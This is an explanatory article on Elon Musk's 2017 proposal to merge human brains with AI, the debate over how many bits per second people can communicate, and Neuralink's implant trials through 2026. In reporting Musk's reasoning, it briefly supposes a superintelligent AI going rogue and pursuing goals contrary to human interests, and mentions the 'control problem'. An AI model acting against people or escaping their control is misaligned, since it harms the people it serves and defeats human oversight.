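# Elon Musk's 2017 proposal that humans merge with AI through a brain interface

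## What Musk said at Asilomar and the argument behind it

In January 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, proposed that people respond to the coming of very powerful artificial intelligence by joining their brains to it. He was speaking on a panel at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Musk thought the future would probably turn out well if a fast electronic connection linked the human brain to computers and the power of AI was open to anyone who wanted it. He had voiced parts of the idea in 2016 and explained it much more fully in the spring of 2017, and later accounts tend to blend these occasions.

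Musk had a superintelligence in mind. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also sat on the panel, defines that as an intelligence "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial*). A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection carries per second, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Bandwidth can differ a good deal between the two directions. A person can read words on a phone faster than they can type them with two thumbs, and Musk complained mainly about the typing. He ultimately wanted a merge, a union of a human mind and an AI so close that the AI counts as part of the person.

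### The conference and the panel

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. The conference followed a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and is best known for producing the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI research. Geneticists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss whether gene editing would end up harming the world (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). Musk attended the 2017 conference and had given the institute $10 million in 2015. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) also lists him among the conference's sponsors.

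The panel met on the afternoon of Saturday 7 January, in a session titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, moderated it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Musk and Bostrom sat with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind; Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, by then at Google; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute; the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell; the philosopher David Chalmers; and the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris. Conn reports that they had to discuss what outcomes are likely if researchers succeed in building human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. Musk's proposal answered the second question. He took it for granted that superintelligence would come, and described a future worth wanting.

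### Musk's remarks, in order

Tegmark opened with a quick poll. In Metz's account, he asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible, and everyone said "Yes" except Musk, who jokingly said "No". The room laughed because everyone there knew that he thought it both possible and very dangerous. The Marketing AI Institute also reports the joke, but says the question was whether superintelligence will actually happen, and that Bostrom answered "probably".

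Musk's timeline was among the fastest on the panel. He said that once an AI matched the most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity together. Several other panelists expected this to take years, and Selman thought machines would pass people in some areas well before others.

Big Think published two write-ups of the recording, with timestamps for most of what followed. Shortly after the thirty-third minute, Musk turned to the question of a good future. "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending," he said, as Metz quotes him. Musk seems to have meant that only a collapse could stop superintelligence from arriving, a point Harris also made on the panel. If so, the useful question is what kind of world with digital superintelligence people would like to live in.

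Musk answered that people are already cyborgs, since a phone and an internet connection give an ordinary person more power than the President of the United States had thirty years earlier. At about the thirty-fifth minute, he complained about bandwidth, relying on a rough picture of the mind as a set of layers. The limbic system, the older part of the brain, handles emotion and drives such as hunger. The cortex, the outer sheet, does most of the thinking and planning. Musk said these two "seem to work together pretty well" because the connection between them is good. In his picture, phones and computers form a further layer, the digital tertiary layer, which is poorly connected to the rest. (Big Think's transcription has "additional tertiary layer" at one point, most likely a mishearing of "digital".) He wanted "a high bandwidth interface to the cortex" so that the digital layer could become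 "more fully symbiotic with the rest of us". According to loose notes of the panel in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he added that the limit lies particularly in output, from person to machine.

About a minute and a half later, he said that an AI joined to people in this way would be "tied to our will, tied to the sum of individual human will". Everyone would have it, so he expected people to stay on fairly equal terms and the result to be "probably more egalitarian than today". He feared that if only a small group had such powers, its members would become dictators with "dominion over Earth".

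Musk returned to both conditions after the fifty-first minute, in the passage people usually quote. According to Big Think, he named them as "democratization of AI" and solving the bandwidth constraint between brain and machine. He then cited a line he credited to the Victorian historian Lord Acton: "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". Musk said the future will be good as long as anyone who wants AI powers can get them and people have "something faster than meat sticks [presumably fingers] to communicate with".

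Musk called for regulation as well as the interface. According to the Trustless Computing Association, he said that AI is a public risk, like aircraft, cars, drugs and food, and so needs regulators, although he finds them "a bit of a buzz kill".

In these accounts, no other panellist takes up the merge, but several talk about politics. Kurzweil argued that engineers could make AI perfectly safe and still fail if the political system turned totalitarian. Bostrom wanted whoever reaches superintelligence first to have a long enough lead to slow down for a few months. Hassabis worried about a race in which developers cut corners on safety. On this evidence, the interface was Musk's own answer to Tegmark's question, and the panel neither adopted nor rejected it. The second condition did draw a response from an MIT questioner, apparently the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who asked whether AI might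 be a winner-take-all technology in which the leader pulls further ahead, and what mechanisms could spread the benefits Musk had in mind.

### What he said elsewhere: neural lace, house cats and staying relevant

The phrase "neural lace" comes from an earlier interview Musk gave to the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg, on stage at the technology site Recode's Code Conference on 1 June 2016. Reuters summarized him as saying that computers would become so powerful that people would need neural laces in their brains to keep up (published in Fortune as *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The comparison with pets comes from the same interview, in which, according to the South China Morning Post, he said that even in a fairly mild future AI would leave people so far behind that it would treat them like house cats. ScienceAlert quoted him as saying, "I don't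 love the idea of being a house cat," and reported that the best remedy he could think of was to add an AI layer to the brain, which would work with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system.

Musk had made much of the Asilomar argument seven months earlier. Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, an anonymous collection of press quotations from the interview, includes the line that people are already cyborgs. It also includes the comparison with the president, though in that version the president was from only twenty years earlier. In September 2016 Musk used nearly the same vocabulary with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-chaired the AI laboratory OpenAI with Musk. According to Inverse, he told Altman that people have "a digital tertiary self" in the form of their email, computers, phones and applications.

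Musk took the term "neural lace" from the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, a science-fiction series that began in 1987. The Culture is a civilisation in which people live alongside vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. In the novels, a neural lace is a fine mesh that grows through its owner's brain and links it to outside machines. Musk's version is an electronic mesh, joined to the brain, that serves as a brain-computer interface.

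The remarks that Big Think quoted from the Asilomar recording do not include the phrase, the house cat or the word "relevant". Those quotations cover only a few minutes of a discussion that ran for more than fifty, so Musk may have said any of these things at another point that afternoon. The phrase and the house cat can safely be attributed to the Code Conference.

The warning about human irrelevance comes from Musk's talk at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017, five weeks after the panel. Even there, "relevant" is the reporter's word, in Fortune (2017), for what people would want to remain. Fortune also paraphrases Musk as saying that people communicate far more slowly than computers and risk becoming useless. His quoted words are milder. He expected "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence", and said it was mostly a matter of bandwidth.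 ITPro's *Elon Musk* adds the figures he used, a trillion bits per second for computers against about ten for people. It also quotes him as saying that a fast interface might solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is whether people can keep a superintelligence from acting against them, and the usefulness problem is whether people would still have anything to contribute if they could.

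### The argument in steps

At Asilomar Musk gave the two conditions and rather little of the reasoning that connects them to safety. The best record of the reasoning is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a very long essay of April 2017 by the blogger Tim Urban, who had interviewed Musk about Neuralink, Musk's new brain-interface company. Urban is sympathetic and explains the plan with a good many metaphors of his own. Musk's quoted words, without the metaphors, yield something like this:

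1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody will prevent it (a factual claim, about the future). AI is "obviously going to surpass human intelligence by a lot", Musk told Urban. In 2015 he had said that people should not build superintelligence at all. By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect, and that he had better help to develop it well.

2. People communicate with computers very slowly, above all in output (a factual claim, about the present). His example was a person moving two thumbs over a phone.

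3. A slow connection leaves the AI separate from the person (an inference from the slowness). If the bandwidth is too low, integration with the AI will be weak, and the AI will "go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to".

4. A separate AI is likelier to turn on people (an inference). The more the AI is "other", in Musk's word, the greater the danger. He supported this with a question: if the AIs are all separate and vastly more intelligent than people, how does anyone make sure that the goals they pursue are not contrary to human interests?

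5. Engineers can build a much faster connection before superintelligence has gone too far (a factual claim, and one that Musk mostly assumes). He did say that the order of events matters, and that the merged interface should not come long after the superintelligence.

6. With a fast connection the AI would be part of the person (an inference, by analogy). The AI "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you", and it would stand to the cortex as the cortex now stands to the limbic system.

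7. If everyone can have such an AI, no person or small group can dominate the rest (an inference, about politics). Musk put it in terms of Superman. If everyone comes from the planet Krypton there is no trouble, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality is a serious problem. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would decide about the future together.

The conclusion is that people should build the interface and spread access to AI, and should do both soon.

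Musk told Urban that humanity might lose control in either of two ways: a small group could monopolise AI, or an AI could go rogue. He was careful to say that neither was certain. Of the two conditions, the interface is meant to address a rogue AI, and wide access a monopoly. OpenAI, which he and others had founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, was at that time meant to help prevent a monopoly by publishing its advances for anyone to use. If only a few people could merge with AI, they would become the dictators he had warned of at Asilomar, so the merge (step 6) without wide access (step 7) could leave everyone else worse off.

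The argument about usefulness is shorter and shares the premise that human output is slow. If machines think far better than people, and people can communicate only slowly, people add nothing. Musk told Urban that the choice was between merging with AI somehow and being "effectively useless or like a pet", and added that a house cat's life would be a good outcome. In this argument the interface has to let people keep up with AI, which is different from keeping AI friendly, because a person could keep pace with a hostile AI or fall far behind a friendly one.

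The phrase "digital tertiary layer" also has two meanings. When Musk talked to Altman, he meant things people already own, and in a later interview, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he again gave the phone, the computer and the watch as examples. In Wait But Why, the phrase also covers an AI system that, as Urban describes it, runs on remote computers, adapts to one person and reaches that person's mind through the interface. Musk thought such a layer could feel like part of its owner: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Step 6 depends on this broader meaning.

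Urban tried to describe what merging with an AI would feel like. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being in two minds. Urban admitted that although the idea made sense to him one night, by the next day he was again picturing the AI as something he would merely talk to.

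He also asked Musk whether an interface to the whole brain would be enough, since a person would still think vastly more slowly than a computer. Musk granted that it would not solve every problem, but said that raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better. He called this "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

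## Whether a faster connection would let people keep up with AI

A faster connection would help only if the brain could send out more information than typing and speech allow. Musk assumes it can. In his Dubai talk he put human output at about ten bits per second, and the neuroscientists who have argued hardest against him give the same figure. They mainly disagree about the cause, which Musk thinks is the slowness of typing and speech and his critics think is the brain itself. If the critics are right, a faster connection would change little.

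### Counting the bits in what people do

An information rate measures how much a person's choices narrow down what they might have done. If a person could take any of 1,024 equally likely actions in the next second, learning which one they took provides ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can identify one item out of 1,024. Actions are seldom equally likely, and a highly predictable one carries almost no information. The general formula, from Claude Shannon's information theory, averages over the possibilities: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action and H is the entropy in bits.

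Two neuroscientists at Caltech, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, work through the case of a fast typist who copies out a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries only about one bit per character. Letters picked at random from an alphabet of 26 would carry about 4.7 bits each, but English is very predictable. A reader who has got as far as "alphab" learns almost nothing from the last two letters. Expert typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

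The calculation also ignores how hard the typist hits each key and whether a keystroke is a millisecond late, because neither changes the text. It counts only differences that matter to some task, and much of the later dispute comes from that choice. The rate also depends on how the text is encoded. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gets 190 raw bits per second for about four words per second by counting six characters per word and eight bits per character. At one bit per character, the same words carry 24 bits per second.

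### Ten bits per second, with or without fingers

Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that remove the movement or separate it from the thinking. Their best case is blindfolded speedcubing, in which the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record attempt, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and turned it for roughly seven. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, without having to express any of it. Studying the cube took almost as long as turning it, but should have been much faster if hands were the bottleneck.

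Zheng and Meister collected these rates, among others:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a flashing lamp | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 17.7 |
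| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |

"Ten" is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. The speech figure includes some of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. A comfortable narration of 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second if it is calculated the same way as typing. Several of the people in the table are also champions, whereas the average volunteer in a large Finnish typing study typed 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), or about four bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports roughly 5 to 6 bits per second for pointing with an ordinary mouse. Musk has a point about thumbs being slow, but a slow typist can communicate about three times faster by talking, without surgery.

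The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate the ratio between what the senses gather and what behaviour uses at about 100 million to one, and they call it perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time (even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another), but nobody has found the neural mechanism that forces it to. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely cause, since the front of the human brain has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains.

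Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink implant at about ten bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone. People feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can say, a feeling Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". Because a person could do any of a thousand things in the next second, it seems as though they could do them all at once.

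That prediction goes somewhat beyond the data, because every measurement ends in something a person did with an ordinary body, even if only reciting digits 15 minutes later. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low rates but notes that there could still be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, whose size is still an empirical question. The cube result makes a much faster stream less likely, but it concerns taking in and holding information, and people might still be able to send a large amount of stored information quickly.

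### Movement, experience and what the figure omits

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times. He and Andrew Pruszynski made the case in a 2025 Comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

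Zheng and Meister had already replied to the argument that people unconsciously absorb huge amounts of detail. They pointed to an experiment in which the visual systems of kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a world where edges covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. That adaptation amounts to learning log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over the kittens' entire early development. This is a good answer to that argument, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point, which is about controlling a body from moment to moment.

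Matt Angle, who has a commercial interest as head of the implant company Paradromics, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that posture alone could carry about 465 bits per second. He counts 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This figure is a capacity, and it assumes that every joint moves independently and every position is equally likely. Measured the way a typist's output is measured, the rate would be lower, perhaps much lower. But counting finer angles and more joints could raise the capacity well past 465, and a person steering a robot body might want to use much of it.

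None of this helps Musk's case very much, because he wants people to exchange ideas with an AI, and the extra bits are in balance, grip and muscle correction. Sauerbrei himself called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle grants that the low figures undermine the idea that an implant would free the mind from a slow body, and he defends high data rates mainly for the sake of experience. Someone who throws a ball at one hoop for a cat and another for a dog makes a one-bit decision each time, but nobody would swap the game for a voice that said "cat" and waited for them to answer "left". That seems right, and it is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, but it doesn't show that implants would help people keep up with a superintelligence.

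### Whether words throw thoughts away

Musk's best answer is that bits of speech are the wrong measure. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that a speaker has to guess at the listener's state of mind, compress a concept into a few syllables, and hope that the listener reconstructs something similar. He called this "very lossy", meaning that the compression permanently discards detail. He thought that much of the brain's work goes into this compression. A direct link might pick up the concept before it is compressed.

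There is decent evidence for the first half of this claim. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares, with each listener supplying the content. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", and the people assumed that everyone else shared theirs. Putting a memory into words can also impair it. When 22 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment, people who had described a face were 16 percentage points worse at picking it out afterwards. Thought can also survive the loss of language, since people with severe aphasia, in which brain damage impairs language, may still do algebra and work out what other people are thinking.

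Words do leave things out, but Musk's argument also requires the missing part to be large, to be present in the brain in a form a device can read, and to flow faster than about ten bits a second. The available evidence does not establish this. Thinking without words could be about as slow as thinking with them, and the cubers and card champions, whose tasks depend little on sentences, still take in less than twice as many bits per second as a fast typist puts out. Zheng and Meister concede, however, that experiments on the front of the brain mostly use very simple tasks, such as a mouse choosing between two stimuli, which may make its activity look simpler than it is.

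Musk conceded to Fridman that having to compress their thoughts may be healthy for people because it forces them to work out what matters, and that with more bandwidth they would probably ramble. He compared this to software, which has become bloated as memory has become cheaper, but said people still prefer the bigger computer.

A fair test would use information that a person already has and the machine lacks, since the memory records suggest that people take in new material slowly. Volunteers might picture a childhood kitchen while a decoder reconstructs it from their brain activity, and experimenters could check the result against old photographs. They should count only details that an AI could not have guessed from kitchens in general, and compare the rate with that of the same people talking, typing and drawing. A sustained rate of several hundred correct bits per second, in reconstructions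 the volunteers recognised as what they had meant, would be strong evidence against the "Musk illusion" argument. If extra electrodes reduced errors but the rate levelled off near that of speech, Musk's reply would have failed.

### Reading from the brain

The volunteers' recognition matters because an implant can collect far more data than its owner means to send. Jiang separates the signals an interface can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and the information a person can use, confirm or express. Engineers often use "bandwidth" to mean the amount of signal recorded, which can grow a thousandfold with little increase in the information a person can use, confirm or express.

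More electrodes are still useful because an implant may have to record a great deal of noisy activity to recover a slow stream of words reliably. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which must take a sharp photograph even though the billing department needs only the few characters on the number plate. The early gains can be substantial, especially for people who cannot speak or move, and software that predicts the next word can save users from spelling it out.

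Once the connection is fast enough, the person becomes the limit on speed. A word may be active in the brain even though the speaker is about to reject it for another. People also prepare movements and cancel them, and have feelings they would rather not share. An interface that transmitted all this would be faster, but Jiang argues that it becomes communication only when the person selects it and stands by it, and attention and working memory limit how quickly anyone can do that. Without that step, the AI would learn a lot about its user, but the user would not communicate any more than before.

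### Writing to the brain

Keeping up with AI also means taking in its output, which Musk largely neglects when he complains about thumbs. Bostrom had addressed this in *Superintelligence* (2014), three years before he sat on the Asilomar panel. He argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant more safely and cheaply through their eyes, ears and hands, and have no need to "plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the large visual cortex is highly adapted to finding meaning in them. (Xie and Alanwar trace a similar figure to recordings from guinea pigs, scaled up to the human eye; Zheng and Meister say it could be as high as 100 million.) Sending the brain more data would do little for thinking unless the brain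 could also make sense of it faster.

Bostrom's second argument is against the hope of skipping words and loading ideas directly into the brain. Computers can swap files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own patterns for concepts from its own experience, and probably spreads each concept over many neurons. One person's understanding of calculus therefore couldn't simply be copied into another brain. An AI might learn the patterns of a single brain, which would help it read that person's ideas. This would help less with writing ideas into the brain, because the AI would often have to convey an idea the person has never had, for which there is no existing pattern to activate.

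Skills look even harder to transfer, because a pianist's ability depends on their own hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes. Copying the activity of their cortex into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist, although Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into the brain.

For now, people mostly follow an AI's work by reading it, at 28 to 45 bits per second. Skimmers can reach about 60 characters a second, but they understand less. Even the connection Musk hopes for would not close the gap that worries him. In Dubai, he said computers communicate at a trillion bits per second, which is 100 billion times faster than a person at ten bits per second. He told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in about five years. A person with that connection would still be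 a million times slower than the computer, even if their brain could somehow use all of it.

Directing an AI is less demanding than matching it. At ten bits per second, a person could choose one of about a thousand courses of action every second, and Musk suggested to Fridman that humans might remain useful as a "source of will". But people would have to understand the options, which depends on how fast they can take in information and think it over. A faster way to communicate their choice would not speed that up.

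## Neuralink from 2016 to 2026

When Musk spoke at Asilomar, he already had a company working on the faster connection. He and eight scientists and engineers had founded Neuralink on 21 June 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Neuralink*, about six months before the panel. Two of the other founders, Philip Sabes and Paul Merolla, also attended the conference, and the caption of the conference photograph names them. The public first heard of Neuralink in March 2017, a few weeks before Urban published his long essay about it.

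Neuralink aims to help people with paralysis and other serious conditions, and to join people to AI. On the second aim, Fortune (2022) quotes Musk as saying that even if AI turns out to be benign "we will be left behind", but that with an interface "we can actually go along for the ride". The company's official mission is to build a general-purpose interface that will give independence back to people whom medicine cannot yet help and later "unlock human potential". This wording is vaguer and does not mention AI, although "human potential" could easily include it. In May 2026 the company's president, DJ Seo, gave a talk to investors about connecting brains and AI.

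Neuralink's medical work is also a route to Musk's aim of merging humans with AI. Musk accepted from the start that he would have to treat a disease first, as the journalist Antonio Regalado noted in *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, a sceptical MIT Technology Review article from April 2017. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe in patients.

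### How the implant works

Neuralink's current device, the N1, is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. A robot inserts its 64 flexible threads a few millimetres into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, and steers them around blood vessels. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* describes each thread as thinner than a hair, with 16 electrodes. The device therefore has 1,024 electrodes.

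When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which a nearby electrode can pick up. Electronics in the implant separate spikes from background noise as they occur, and the implant sends the result by radio to a computer or phone. In 2021, Neuralink published a description of a chip that does this separation for 1,024 electrodes. On the computer or phone, a decoder, software fitted to that person's brain activity, infers the intended movement. When someone with a paralysed arm tries to move their hand to the right, the decoder detects the pattern of firing associated with that movement and the cursor moves right.

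People have received implants with fewer electrodes than Neuralink first described. According to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, Neuralink's 2019 paper reported arrays of up to 3,072 electrodes, and the company's targets are more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. Early in 2026, Musk announced a next implant with three times the capability, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026). Neuralink's list of updates, which runs to the end of October 2026, does not record anyone receiving that implant.

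### Scoring a cursor in bits per second

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid. The screen shows a grid of squares, one of them lights up, and the player moves the cursor there and clicks. The usual formula for tasks of this kind is:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct clicks, W the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. Each correct click is worth more bits when the grid has more squares. Wrong clicks count against the player because, on a keyboard, each mistake would take another keystroke to undo.

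Suppose a player faces a grid of 30 by 30, or 900 squares, and in one minute makes 50 correct clicks and two wrong ones. Subtracting the wrong clicks from the correct ones leaves 48 net clicks in 60 seconds, or 0.8 per second. Each net click is worth log₂(899), or about 9.8 bits, so the score is 9.8 × 0.8, or about 7.8 bits per second.

The computer picks the square, so the score measures how fast and accurately someone can point, not how much they communicate. A person choosing among four likely links on a web page sends at most two bits with each click, however precisely they can steer the cursor. The implant also sends, or could send, data at a far higher rate than the score. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from a fan site, puts the capacity of the radio link at about 100,000 times the score of Neuralink's first user, or roughly a million bits per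 second. Musk's hope of reaching a megabit per second within five years therefore can't depend on a faster radio.

### Noland Arbaugh's implant

That first user was Noland Arbaugh, who had lived with quadriplegia for eight years after a spinal cord injury. He received his implant in January 2024 at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix. Before that, he controlled a tablet with a mouth-held stick, which a carer had to put in place and which he could use only while sitting up. With the implant he could play chess and Civilization VI lying in bed, and in one week he used it for 69 hours. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that he scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, a world record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant.

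In the weeks after surgery, threads began to pull out of Arbaugh's brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, Popular Science reported, and his daily best fell to around two bits per second. He asked whether the team could remove, repair or replace the implant, but they said they would rather avoid another operation and gather more information. The engineers instead made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and improved how it turned that activity into movement. His score climbed back to 8.0 bits per second and later reached 9.51, close to the ten or so that Neuralink's engineers managed with an ordinary mouse.

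He did this with about 15% of his electrodes. For moving a cursor, better software made up for the loss of the rest, which is some evidence against the view that more electrodes will by themselves make people communicate much faster. More complex tasks, such as speech or control of a whole arm, may well need more electrodes than this.

The second participant, Alex, received his implant in July 2024. Surgeons reduced his brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no thread retraction in the first month. However, ElonX counts only about 400 of his electrodes as active. A thread can presumably stay in place and still have electrodes too far from a useful neuron. Alex, a former automotive technician, was controlling a cursor within five minutes of connecting. On his second day he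 designed a mount for his charger, which was then 3D-printed.

### From three participants to more than thirty

Three people had implants at the end of the first year and had used them for a combined 4,900 hours or more, according to The Debrief (2025). The number of people with implants reached 21 in January 2026 and passed 30 by November. Alex became the first of them to control a robotic arm. In June 2026 surgeons inserted the threads straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, for the first time and left it intact. In July Neuralink showed participants driving powered wheelchairs by thought, including steering, reversing and adjusting the seat (Basenor, *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds*, 2026).

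These gains are large for people who cannot move their arms, but cursor scores have risen more slowly. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the normal range for able-bodied people using a mouse, and says several participants have exceeded it, one of them within his first week. The record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink set with software first trained to find general patterns in 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. The same method kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

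The rise from 4.6 to 11.32 bits per second is an increase of about two and a half times in under three years. In August 2024 Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected 100 bits per second and then 1,000 on the way to a megabit, which would now require an increase of about 88,000 times. So far the implants have let paralysed people match and slightly exceed the speed of a hand on a mouse. This fits Zheng and Meister's prediction of about ten bits per second, although Webgrid is a weak test of it. Players must see a square light up before they can click on it, so the game would limit even someone whose thoughts could travel much faster.

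### Speech

Neuralink's VOICE trial is for people who have lost the ability to speak. The participant tries to say a sentence, or says it silently, and the decoder works out the words from their brain activity. On 28 October 2026 the company announced that one participant with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys muscle control, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of the participant's words wrong.

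These figures are good but incomplete. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the trial, which mainly measures harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months, with speech as a secondary measure. Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was choosing the words or reading them from a prompt. The Chinese blogger 老孙去也 raises both points in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) and argues that university teams are still ahead in some respects. In 2023 a Stanford implant reached 62 words a minute with the same size of vocabulary, but got 23.8% of the words wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words a minute that year.

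The best evidence from everyday life comes from the University of California, Davis. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used its implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and spoke over 180,000 sentences with it. His family could help start and stop the system. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he worked full time and did not need researchers on hand. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports accuracy above 99% in controlled tests and 92% in ordinary use. That difference is a reason to be cautious about a figure from one person's first week. Neuralink's advantage is that it makes the threads, robot, wireless implant and software together, which should make it easier to treat many people the same way.

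The speeds below are easier to compare with the earlier estimates of human output when converted to bits the way typing speeds were. The conversion ignores errors.

| Output | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with a Stanford implant, record in 2017 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech, UCSF, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Speech at home, UC Davis, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
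| Speech, Neuralink, first week of one participant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Comfortable narration with an ordinary voice | 160 | 13 |

The speed at which people can communicate through brain implants rose nearly tenfold between 2017 and 2023. It has hardly changed since, and the fastest implants are still about half as fast as a person reading aloud. Implants have instead become more accurate and more reliable for use at home, as patients would want.

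In late October 2026, Neuralink demonstrated something closer to Musk's original idea. A VOICE participant silently said "Hey Neuralink" and an instruction, and Grok, an AI agent from Musk's own companies, carried out the task on a computer. The participant no longer had to press a button because the system detected from his brain activity when he meant to speak. Губайловский reports that the company calls this an early demonstration of working directly with AI through an implant. It is a real convenience for someone who cannot speak, but only a modest step towards the merge, since the participant sent the agent a sentence and waited for it to do the work, much as anyone else can with a phone.

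### Devices that record more

Paradromics (2026), which Angle runs, announced in September that the first person with its Connexus implant had spoken in real time. She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports the company's headline figure, an information rate of over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times Neuralink's first results.

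The figure of 200 bits per second comes from an experiment on sheep. The researchers played tones to the animals and used the implant to work out from brain activity which tones they had heard. The result shows that the device can read a great deal of information from a brain when experimenters supply that information as sound, but not that a person could send out 200 bits per second of their own choosing. A test with a person's own intentions might give a far lower figure, and the difference would be evidence about whether the implant or the brain sets the limit.

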